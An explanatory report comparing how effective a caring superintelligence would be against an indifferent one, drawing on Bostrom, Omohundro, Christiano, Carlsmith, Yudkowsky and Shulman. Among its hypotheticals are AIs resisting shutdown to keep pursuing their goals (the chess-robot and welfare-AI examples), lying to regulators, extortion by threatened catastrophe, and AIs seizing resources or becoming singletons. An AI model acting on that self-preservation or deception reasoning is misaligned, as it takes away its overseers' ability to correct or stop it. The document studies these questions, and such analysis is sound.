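# Would a superintelligent AI be more or less effective if it cared about human values?

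## What exactly is being compared?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No system yet fits that description. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence must surpass the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community achieve what no single person could, but they don't qualify either, because their parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

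A superintelligence's behaviour depends on its goals as well as its ability, so this report compares two AIs of equal ability with different goals. The caring AI has human welfare, or what humans value, among its ultimate goals, while the indifferent AI's goals give humans no weight. Some writers expect care to make an AI less effective, because it rules out useful plans, gives enemies something to threaten and diverts resources. Others think care would barely reduce effectiveness, or that human-like values would make an agent steadier and easier to cooperate with. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "effective" and "caring" each have several meanings.

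### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a person might want money to buy a house. The standard example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's version, it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It harms people without malice, because they are made of matter it can use and might try to stop it.

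In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as in a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible mind. By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

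Indifference in this sense is not ignorance. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation: a paperclip maximiser could write better ethics papers than any human and still have no motive to act on them, because acting on them would not produce more paperclips. So the indifferent AI in this comparison may know what people value as well as the caring one does, and can use the knowledge to bargain, persuade or deceive. (Some critics deny that so able a mind would hold on to so pointless a goal, a dispute about which goals survive when a mind rebuilds itself.)

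Agents with very different final goals may still want many of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracted them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. Even if nobody programmed it to value survival or property, the robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take what resources it can, because more hardware would help it play.

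Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology, more resources, and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals from changing. An agent tries to do this because its future self will work for those goals only if it still has them.

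This argument applies to good goals as well as bad ones. An AI that wants to cure every disease has reason to want laboratories, computing power and its own continued existence. It also has reason to protect its benevolence. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because real care includes wanting to keep caring. Both AIs in the comparison therefore want survival and resources. They differ in what they would do with the resources, and perhaps in what they would refuse to do to get them.

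### What orthogonality leaves open

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. This is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't settle whether an agent's goals affect what it can achieve. Two equally intelligent agents could still differ in effectiveness, depending on what they are trying to do and the conditions they face.

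In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, as a claim about which agents can exist. He doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he sets aside two kinds of goal. One kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be much less efficient. The other is so complicated that the agent could not function on any reasonable scale, such as a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. Human values are far less complicated than that, since human brains already hold them, at least roughly, so a superintelligence should have little trouble storing them. Working out what they imply in unfamiliar cases might take more effort.

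Two AIs of "equal ability" can also differ in effectiveness. Armstrong uses "intelligent" to mean good at achieving one's goals in general situations. The word "general" matters because without it, two equally intelligent AIs might seem equally effective by definition. With it, two agents can be equally good across all the tasks anyone might set them, yet differ in how well they achieve their actual goals when competing in the same world.

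### Three meanings of "effective"

An agent can be effective at achieving its own goals (achievement), at gaining influence against rivals (influence), or at keeping its goals and its ability to act on them while it changes itself and makes mistakes (durability).

An AI can achieve its goal while losing influence. Suppose a caring AI and an indifferent AI each start with 100 units of wealth, and whatever they invest doubles within a year. The indifferent AI invests everything. The caring AI spends half its wealth on human flourishing at the start of each year and invests the other half, so it ends every year with the 100 units it began with. After five years, the indifferent AI has 3,200 units and the caring AI still has 100. The caring AI has spent 250 units on people, and if its goal was for people to flourish in each of those years, it has achieved that goal. But its share of the total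 wealth has fallen from half to about 3 per cent. If the indifferent AI then takes the rest, the flourishing ends too, so a loss of influence can lead to a loss of achievement later.

The caring AI falls behind here because it spends early. A paperclip maximiser that turned half its wealth into paperclips every year would also be stuck at 100, and a caring AI could invest first and help people later. The strategy-stealing assumption, named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, concerns whether a caring AI can always match a rival in this way.

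Durability can diverge from both. An AI might expand by making successors without ever checking whether they share its goals. Because it spends no time or resources on checking, it may grow faster than a careful rival. After many generations, its descendants might own most of the available resources and use them for something the original never wanted. Conversely, an AI could preserve its goals perfectly but control only one small building, leaving it few resources to pursue them.

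A fair comparison of achievement has to account for how difficult each goal is. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could succeed within a day, while an AI that wanted every person to live well might need centuries, but we couldn't infer from this whether caring about human values had hindered either of them. A better measure compares how much of its goal an agent achieves with how much an equally able agent could achieve of the same goal if nobody opposed it. Influence is simpler to compare, since rivals often compete for the same land, energy and allies. This may be why arguments about whether good values can win tend to shift towards influence, even when they began with achievement.

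### Three meanings of "caring"

People also use "caring" for at least three properties of an AI. It may value human welfare as a final goal. It may obey side constraints, which are rules, such as not lying or killing, that hold even when breaking them would serve its goals. Or it may be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

Suppose an AI is developing a vaccine, and lying to the regulator would bring approval forward by a month. An AI that valued only welfare would lie if it expected that to save lives on balance, while one with a side constraint against lying would not. Now suppose its operators order it to shut down halfway through the work. A corrigible AI would stop, but one that valued only welfare would be in the same position as Omohundro's chess robot. Its concern for welfare would give it a reason to resist, because it could not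 save anyone once it was off.

A paperclip maximiser could also be made never to lie, or to let its operators switch it off, while placing no value on any human being. Such a rule would have to be part of what the agent wants, because, as Omohundro warned, an intelligent system treats a barrier between it and its goals as a problem to solve. For instance, if its designers gave it a revulsion to rewriting its own code, it might build another agent to do the rewriting.

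Each property limits an AI in a different way. Promoting human welfare takes resources, side constraints rule out options, and corrigibility lets other people decide whether the AI survives. An argument that one of these properties severely limits an AI therefore doesn't show that the others do. Without further qualification, "caring AI" will mean an AI that values human welfare or what humans value, whether or not it also has side constraints or accepts shutdown.

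### What "human values" covers

"Human values" could mean anything a human has ever wanted, which would cover nearly everything. Armstrong, in arguing that AIs could have a vast range of goals, points out that the human range already includes those of saints, firefighters, serial killers and the many people who used to enjoy torture as a public spectacle. Those who ask whether an AI would do better with human values mean a more flattering selection. Joe Carlsmith, whom Forethought's *Consciousness and competition* describes as a philosopher working at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, gives typical examples when he explains what he means by goodness: consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering, and adequate reflection on what is good.

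Nobody has settled what belongs on such a list or how to weigh the items. Bostrom left open how a friendly superintelligence should understand friendliness and divide its goodwill among people and nonhuman creatures. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview that Wiblin summarises, would rather give AIs prosocial drives than have them promote a particular moral view. Specialists also disagree about whether there are objective moral truths. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which, among those working on the nature of morality, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are, and about 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

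What an AI cares about matters for its effectiveness because some versions of care take far fewer resources to satisfy than others. Bostrom observed that if a superintelligence could bestow enormous benefits, even a tiny share of them would guarantee a person a very long and very good life. An AI that wanted only this for everyone could provide it with a small part of its resources, whereas one that wanted as much happiness as the universe can hold would never have any to spare. In that respect, the second AI would be a lot like a paperclip maximiser.

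### Whose work, whose values, and which costs

Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: the labour, the values directing the labour, and the things those values are about. Suppose you hire a guard to protect your children. The guard supplies the labour, you supply the values directing it, and the children are what those values are about. Most workers today supply both the labour and the values, and much of their work is for their own benefit, so the distinction is easy to miss.

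Carlsmith thinks biological humans will almost certainly be unable to compete with advanced AIs as workers. Human values could still compete, because AIs could work as hard for human ends as for any others. An AI that cares about human values can out-earn or out-plan every human just as an indifferent one can, so this ability is no evidence that caring makes an AI less effective. Any disadvantage has to come from what the AI values. An AI that values frail biological people must shelter and defend them, which a rival that values paperclips doesn't need to do.

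Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of disadvantage. The alignment tax is the extra time, money and other resources needed to give an AI the intended values. Other disadvantages come from the values themselves. Suppose a company spends an additional year training and testing its AI to make sure that it cares about people, while a competitor skips this and launches first. That year is alignment tax. If the finished AI then turns down a profitable fraud, it loses that profit because of its values, and would lose it even if the training had required no extra resources.

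Building a superintelligence that cares about human values may well be much harder than building one that doesn't. Bostrom stressed that a mind can be possible without being easy to build, and he thought it easier to make an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with a human-like set of values. But once two equally capable superintelligences exist, the difficulty of building them no longer matters, apart from any head start gained by the one that was easier to build. The comparison is about how the values themselves help or hinder each system.

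### One AI or many

The importance of influence depends on whether an AI has competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A friendly superintelligent machine could be such a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A caring singleton could spend half its wealth on people every year without fear that a thriftier rival would overtake it. Durability would matter more, though. Bostrom notes that when one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or set it an example, but a singleton has no neighbours to do this.

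In a world of many competing AIs, influence may determine everything else. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on such worlds, discusses a worry from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". AIs can replicate very quickly, so their numbers may grow until each has barely enough to survive on. Under that pressure, an agent that does anything for reasons other than survival puts its survival at risk. Strategic considerations among rivals also complicate the argument from instrumental convergence, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how. For example, an AI that starts late may have no reason to expand if others have already secured everything within reach.

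One situation may also follow the other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, which could happen if a breakthrough in AI gave a single agency a decisive lead. A caring AI might be perfectly effective as a singleton but never become one, if caring prevented it from gaining that lead.

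## Could a caring AI simply do whatever an indifferent one would do?

A caring AI and a paperclip maximiser need many of the same things to reach their goals, so perhaps the caring AI can do exactly what the maximiser does and differ only in how it uses the resources it gains. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing against a paperclip maximiser. The two behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian turns its resources into happy minds and the maximiser turns its resources into paperclips. If Carlsmith has described the contest correctly, caring does not put an AI at a disadvantage during it.

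AI researchers call this "strategy-stealing", a name they borrowed from game theory.

### The argument in games

In game theory, strategy-stealing is a way of proving that the second player in certain games can't have a guaranteed win. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that won every time. The first player could put a cross anywhere, pretend she hadn't moved yet, and follow that strategy herself. If it called for a square she already occupied, she could play anywhere else, since an extra cross never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

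The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results, and if an extra move is never a disadvantage. It fails in chess, where a player who would rather pass sometimes has to make a move that ruins her position. It also fails in Go when White gets bonus points for moving second, because the two sides are no longer equal. Even where the proof works, it doesn't provide a strategy to follow.

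The proof doesn't apply directly to competing AIs, because they wouldn't take turns and might share the prize. Researchers have kept only its underlying idea, which is that if two players have the same options, any winning plan available to one is also available to the other.

### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor worked out a version for many players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player chooses an action, and then they divide a fixed prize, which could stand for control over the future. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The division may also depend on a fact no player knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

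Suppose an indifferent AI and 99 groups of humans compete for a prize, and all 100 players have equal ability. Each human group copies the AI's method of choosing an action, and if the method involves rolling dice, each group rolls its own. All 100 players are in the same position, so each can expect 1 per cent of the prize, and the humans together can expect 99 per cent. The humans don't need to discover the hidden fact, because it affects everyone alike, or to be better organised than the AI, because each group acts independently.

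In general, Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. The 99 per cent figure is the case where k = 100. When k = 2, a caring AI with half the world's resources can expect to keep half.

A minority has no such protection. In another of Taylor's games, every player names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular one split the prize. If more than half the players form a coalition, they can agree on a number at random, leaving each outsider a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing it. So a caring AI that starts with a third of the world's resources can't be sure of keeping a third if everyone else works together. Even a majority can't always be sure of its full share, because, as a commenter on Taylor's proof pointed out, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players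 can be sure of only half the prize.

It isn't surprising that a large enough group can expect a share in proportion to its size, but copying a rival's strategy is difficult. If an AI gets rich by mining a lithium deposit it owns, nobody else can mine the same deposit. Its rivals would have to copy something more general, such as its method for spotting undervalued land, and Taylor admits it isn't obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour. This is less of a problem between two equally able superintelligences, because the caring AI could work out good plans for its own circumstances without watching its rival.

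### Christiano's assumption

In 2019, Christiano stated the copying step as an explicit assumption. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI, such as the indifferent one, has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Christiano's humans have AIs working for them, so he wasn't assuming that unaided people could keep up with machines.

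He called influence "flexible" if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money, energy and computing power are flexible, unlike a factory that can only make paperclips. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. If they secure the resources first, they can take their time to decide.

Christiano finds the assumption plausible mainly because of instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser with a long-term plan has little reason to make paperclips early on, because the same steel could go into factories that would make far more of them later. It will spend most of its effort on gaining and protecting resources that are useful for many different goals, and humans can do the same for their own ends.

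He concluded that the assumption isn't really true and listed eleven ways it might fail, but he thought it a good enough approximation to work with. Some of his readers thought the list was reason to abandon the assumption. However, several of the difficulties they raised concern humans rather than caring AIs. People quarrel, have trouble deciding what they want, and may not understand the AIs acting for them. A caring superintelligence is a single agent as capable as its rival, so it has a better chance of keeping up than a divided humanity would.

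### Wanting power as a means

The argument also assumes an AI that wants power only as a means can pursue it as effectively as one that wants power for its own sake. We might doubt this, since people who love chess often work harder at it than people who play for prize money.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers the objection by following a plan from its final goal down to a single action. A paperclip maximiser needs matter to make paperclips, so it must explore space, which requires probes. To build a probe, it must gather the materials in one place, so it lays rails for a cart full of titanium. At the bottom level of the plan, it moves a lever. At each level, it must avoid undermining the levels above; for instance, it shouldn't lay the rails through the probe factory.

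An AI that wanted to make paperclips would need almost the same plan as one that only wanted to hoard matter, with one more level at the top that covers what the matter is for. Nearly all the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a probe, so Yudkowsky expects the hoarder to have hardly any advantage. Replacing paperclips with human welfare would also change the top level, though it might add some checks further down.

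Chess programs suggest that wanting the means for their own sake can even be a weakness. The best ones choose whichever move is most likely to lead to a win, even if it gives up the queen. They have no separate parts for protecting the queen at all costs or fighting for the centre of the board. By contrast, an AI that loved acquiring land might keep buying it after land had stopped being useful.

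Yudkowsky grants that caring might take some extra thought. An AI that wants a good future might, for example, have to check that none of the programs it runs are sentient. If such checks used 5 per cent more computation, he argues, the AI should accept this, because subordinates that needed less computation but cared only about hoarding resources would never give them back.

This shows what a caring AI ought to build, but not whether it could keep up with a rival that skips the checks. Suppose the checks cut the growth of its wealth from 100 to 95 per cent a year. After ten years it would have 78 per cent of its rival's wealth, which may be tolerable, but after a hundred years it would have only 8 per cent. Slower growth compounds, so it matters much more than a small one-time loss, unless growth soon reaches a limit.

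### Learning without curiosity

Similar reasoning applies to the drives that make humans good at learning. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether a superintelligence would need to feel curious. Humans investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out. An AI could instead decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much it expects the information to improve its decisions.

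Suppose an AI notices a discoloured patch of ground. Digging uses 1 unit of resources, and there is a 1 per cent chance of finding something worth 500 units. The expected return is 5 units, so the AI digs without feeling any curiosity. It might not know the odds for this patch, but it could learn from past cases that such oddities are worth a quick look. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would work better than human curiosity, which evolved before science did and often fades when students reach the mathematics of lightning. They compare adding curiosity to such an AI with taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them when you need to, and the drug wouldn't help you buy groceries.

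They make the same argument about boredom. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up one galaxy trying different recipes, then a billion more making the best one. A human would get bored, but the AI would already have done all the exploring its goal required.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI will end up with human-like feelings. If they are right, neither an indifferent AI nor a caring one loses anything by lacking curiosity. A caring AI can want people to lead curious and playful lives while doing its own research by calculation, because caring about human values doesn't require thinking like a human. However, their argument is based on analogies and decision theory, not on tests of superintelligent minds, and they acknowledge that real AIs may have messier motives. The argument is most convincing when an AI can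 estimate reasonably well what a discovery would be worth.

### How much sunlight does Earth use?

So far, the caring AI has been able to put off using any resources for people. But if it wants the people alive today to survive, it has to leave them somewhere to live in the meantime. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on how much else the AI has.

Imagine that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell. It could leave a gap so that light still reached Earth. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. Earth's share of the light is therefore

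πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

With R = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth about 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault won't necessarily give you the money just because he can easily afford it. An indifferent AI would close the gap in the shell because the extra light would bring it slightly more of whatever it wanted. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who think we are safe because the solar system is large, but his figure also shows how little an AI would give up if it wanted to spare us.

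Keeping people alive would take even less than this. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, or around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but even if only a thousandth of it became food, feeding everyone would take about half a per cent of Earth's sunlight. The AI could leave us the rest for forests, oceans and weather.

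The AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. In theory, a computer's energy limits how many calculations it can do each second, and most of that energy is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible might therefore take the Sun apart. Earth would then get no sunlight, even if the AI left a gap in its collectors.

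An AI that dismantled the Sun could still give Earth a replacement. Hydrogen fusion turns about 0.7 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. A fusion-powered lamp that aimed all its light at Earth could supply a billion years of sunlight at the present level using roughly four trillionths of the Sun's mass. The AI would also have to keep Earth in a suitable orbit, but all this would still take only a small share of the resources available to an AI that could dismantle a star. If people insisted on keeping the real Sun, however, the AI would have to give up nearly all the matter in the solar system. How much an AI gives up by caring therefore depends heavily on whether it has to give people what they need or exactly what they ask for.

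### The early years

These calculations begin with an AI that already has the resources of a solar system. A new superintelligence, however, would presumably start on Earth, in buildings that people own, and would need the same land, metals and electricity as everyone else. The table shows Earth's share of the AI's potential resources at different stages.

| What the AI can use | Earth's share |
|---|---|
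| Earth alone | All of it |
| The four rocky planets, by mass | About half |
| All the planets, by mass | About 0.2 per cent |
| The Sun and planets, by mass | About 3 parts in a million |
| The Sun's light | Less than half a billionth |

An AI that left Earth alone would give up a fixed amount of resources, which would matter less as its other resources grew. The loss would be enormous at first, when the AI couldn't yet leave the planet and would have to share it, perhaps by keeping its factories small enough not to overheat the air or crowd out farmland.

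Suppose a caring AI uses only a tenth of Earth's industrial resources, and its industry doubles every year. An indifferent AI on a similar planet uses all the resources there and grows at the same rate. The caring AI will be about three years and four months behind, the time it takes to grow tenfold. If it had no rivals, this delay would hardly matter over the life of a star. The delay would matter most while the outcome of a competition was still undecided. If both AIs were on the same planet, a rival with a three-year head start might be able to seize the other nine tenths of the resources and then the caring AI's share.

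### Filling the universe with happiness

Once AIs spread beyond the solar system, caring about human values might put them at almost no disadvantage. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run future, imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could spread first and start creating these happy lives once there was nowhere left to go.

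Both civilisations would send out probes that land on new worlds, copy themselves and launch the copies onwards. The probes would need advanced AI, star charts and a huge library of engineering knowledge. Shulman guesses that instructions about what to do after the expansion might add only a billionth to this data. The data would be a small part of the probe compared with its fuel, engines and machinery, so the instructions might slow it down by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as meteorite strikes would make more difference than the extra instructions.

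The instructions wouldn't even have to define happiness. They could tell the probes to obey orders sent later, which is an example of Christiano's flexible influence. The people at home could spend millions of years deciding what a good life involves while the probes kept spreading.

A trillionth's difference in speed between probes would add up to little, because our universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away too quickly for any probe to catch, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. If there were no limit to how far probes could reach, even that small difference would eventually matter, as the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

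The Eudaimonians' goals would also have to survive billions of years of copying. Living things accumulate mutations, but computers can compare several copies and correct errors. Suppose a probe stores three copies of an instruction, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being damaged, and follows whichever version at least two of them share. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more copies being damaged is about three in a trillion. Comparing copies protects the instructions from accidental damage, but not from a mind that decides to change them.

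A civilisation might also go faster by wasting resources, for example by dismantling a whole solar system to give one probe a slight boost. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do this too while there were still many galaxies to reach, because each one they gained would later hold more happy people. They would stop as the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies. (Whether a rival that never stops would gain an advantage is a question about power maximisers.)

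Shulman's fractions are illustrative guesses about machines that nobody knows how to build. His conclusion would hold even if they were quite far off, since a probe that was a millionth slower would be only 10,000 light-years behind after 10 billion years. Fighting is a bigger problem for his argument than speed. If the Locusts could easily invade worlds that had stopped expanding, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to defence. Shulman replies that the distances between stars are vast, and that settlers under threat could use up their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years.

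### What the caring AI must be like

The case for parity depends on the caring AI being as capable as its rival and starting with comparable resources. A large enough alignment tax could leave it permanently behind, even if its values did not themselves make it less effective. The case also depends on plans working equally well for either AI. A plan to make money from cheap electricity probably would, but a plan to threaten to kill a billion people would not, because an AI that wants those people alive has less to gain by carrying out the threat.

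To do whatever an indifferent AI would do, a caring AI must also be patient. An AI that wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible can wait a billion years to produce any. But around 60 million people die every year, so an AI that cares about people alive today would have to devote some of its resources to medicine early on, when they are most limited. Waiting is easy only for an AI that regards future people as a substitute for present ones, and many humans wouldn't call that caring.

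Lastly, the AI's values must concern outcomes rather than the means of reaching them. Carlsmith's utilitarian can match the paperclip maximiser because it is willing to be just as ruthless. An AI with a side constraint against lying can't copy a plan that relies on fraud. Even an AI with no such constraint may object to the harm a plan causes before it succeeds. If the fastest way to reach the stars is to turn the whole Earth into launch sites, the indifferent AI can do that. The caring AI can do the same only if it is prepared to sacrifice everyone now alive for people who don't yet exist.

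## What can an indifferent AI do that a caring one cannot?

An indifferent AI can lie or let people die whenever this helps it, while a caring AI has reasons not to. Each of these freedoms can make strategy-stealing fail, because a caring AI may be unwilling to copy what the indifferent one does. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) lists eleven ways it can fail, several of which are relevant here, and Carlsmith has a shorter list that overlaps with it. The failure Christiano thought most important is that people might learn to build smart AIs but not aligned ones, but that is part of the alignment tax rather than something an indifferent AI can do and a caring one can't.

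### The price of a rule

Side constraints are the easiest handicap to analyse, because all they do is remove plans from a list. Let S be the set of all plans open to an agent, A the smaller set its rules allow, and v(x) the value of plan x to the agent. Then

max v(x) over A ≤ max v(x) over S.

The best plan a rule allows can't beat the best plan overall, because the full set of plans includes every allowed one. The rule makes the AI less effective by the difference between the two, which is zero if the rule allows the best plan overall.

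Suppose two AIs are raising money, and one has a rule against deception. The table gives the value of each plan in two situations.

| Plan | Many honest opportunities | Few honest opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive investors | 100 | 100 |
| Do honest research | 98 | 40 |
| Trade honestly | 90 | 35 |

In the first situation, the rule costs the AI 2 per cent of what it could have earned. If the risk of investors discovering the fraud reduced its value to 95, the rule would cost nothing, because the indifferent AI would do honest research too. In the second situation, the rule costs 60 per cent, perhaps because other firms already own the useful patents.

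A superintelligence should be able to think of a great many plans, so a caring one may lose little by ruling out the dishonest ones. If n plans have values scattered uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the best of them will be worth 100n/(n + 1) on average. Removing one of ten plans at random lowers that average by a little under 1 unit. Removing a hundred of a thousand lowers it by only about a hundredth of a unit, because there is nearly always an honest plan almost as good as the best dishonest one. But forbidden plans may not be scattered at random. They may be concentrated among the most valuable, because people tend to trust each other where most are honest, and a lie gains the most where people are trusting.

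Even a small disadvantage from caring can matter if the winner takes everything. If a caring AI earns 98 while its indifferent rival earns 100, it still has 49.5 per cent of their combined wealth. But if they are bidding for the only site where either could build a decisive weapon, the rival can outbid it.

Rules can also work badly in unforeseen situations. For instance, an AI that must never enter a computer without the owner's permission couldn't remove a virus that a rival had spread to a million machines. An AI that weighed the harms case by case could, but its behaviour would be harder to predict. Anthropic acknowledges that rules have this drawback, but still gives Claude a few absolute ones, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviours. It argues that such rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test.

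### Harm along the way

A caring AI would dislike a strategy that involved suffering, exploitation or tyranny, even if no rule forbade it. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive strategy might involve these things. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that the fastest way to gain resources might use huge numbers of "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a program that can suffer. A rival might even choose this method deliberately, so that nobody who cared about suffering could copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that was possible.

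Suppose a cruel plan would bring an AI 100 units of influence and a clean plan would bring 80. An indifferent AI chooses the cruel plan. If a caring AI counts the suffering as a loss of 30, the cruel plan is worth only 70 to it, so it chooses the clean plan and ends up with 20 fewer units of influence than the indifferent AI. If it counts the suffering as a loss of 10, it chooses the cruel plan and gains as much influence as the indifferent AI, but the outcome is worth only 90 to it. Caring lowers the value of the outcome to the AI by at most 20 units, because it can always choose the clean plan. An AI with a side constraint against cruelty (a rule it never breaks) would give up 20 units of influence in both cases.

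Cruelty might not be efficient. Forced labourers have little reason to volunteer good ideas, and if a superintelligence can investigate things without feeling curious, its subroutines can probably do their work without feeling pain. But Carlsmith warns against being too reassured by history. Liberal societies have competed well for about a hundred years, and that period covers only a small sample of the political arrangements that superintelligences could try.

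### Fragile people

A caring AI has to defend people as well as machines. Christiano pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. He added that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. That vulnerability somewhat offsets the threat when people compete against a machine, but it does so less when both competitors are AIs, because both would need power stations and chip factories while the caring one would also need clean air for its people.

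How much this matters depends on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. If the caring AI could protect everyone with 5 per cent of its resources, it would still be competitive. But if both AIs had 100 units of resources, and each unit the rival used on germs took ten units to block, the rival could use 5 units and force the caring AI to use 50.

As a last resort, the caring AI could put people into cold storage and revive them once the danger passed. Christiano thinks this could work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary, and he doubts that will happen.

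Another reason the AI might need living people is that its goal may depend on what they want. The simplest way to describe human values may be "whatever this person wants", and if everyone died, an AI with that goal would have no way to find out what to do next. An AI with its own conception of human welfare would have failed terribly in that case, but it would still know what it was trying to achieve.

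### Changing what people want

Paul Christiano used himself as an example. If an AI wants whatever he wants, a rival can exploit this by persuading him to want something else, and needn't kill anyone. He suggested that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but he expected them to resist this more than physical isolation from danger, because they would lose touch with one another.

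Some values are also easier to spread than others. It might be easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to pursue something subtler, and a powerful AI could search through millions of arguments for one that worked. People whose values were harder to argue for couldn't copy this strategy. Christiano thought this problem was ultimately more important than the risk of someone manipulating Paul, because it could arise before there were any powerful AIs.

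Lukas Finnveden, who sorted Christiano's eleven failures into groups, noted that agents can coordinate more easily around simple goals, which may be a further advantage. Paperclip maximisers would have little to disagree about, while caring AIs might disagree about whether a life of constant bliss is better than a life of achievement.

A caring AI can avoid the first of these dangers if it doesn't take its goals directly from people. It could notice that a rival had manipulated Paul and keep pursuing what was good for him. But it would have to decide which of Paul's changes of mind came from manipulation and which from learning, and if it got this wrong, Paul might be unable to correct it.

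### Threats

Taylor proved that 99 groups of humans could expect 99 per cent of a prize, but she assumed that the size of the prize was fixed, and a threat works by putting the prize at risk.

Suppose the world is worth 100 units. Caring AIs hold 99 of them, and an indifferent AI holds 1. The indifferent AI has a weapon that would destroy everything, and it demands half the world. If the caring AIs give in, they keep 50 units. If they refuse, they keep 99 if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it isn't. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Refusing is then worth

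99(1 − p),

which is less than 50 once p is above about 49 per cent.

The indifferent AI has only 1 unit to lose. Even if it always carries out its threats, this one is worth making if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the others will give in, since 2 per cent of 50 units is 1 unit. The caring AIs can't copy the strategy, because they would be risking the 99 units they already hold to gain the last one. They would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the indifferent AI would give in.

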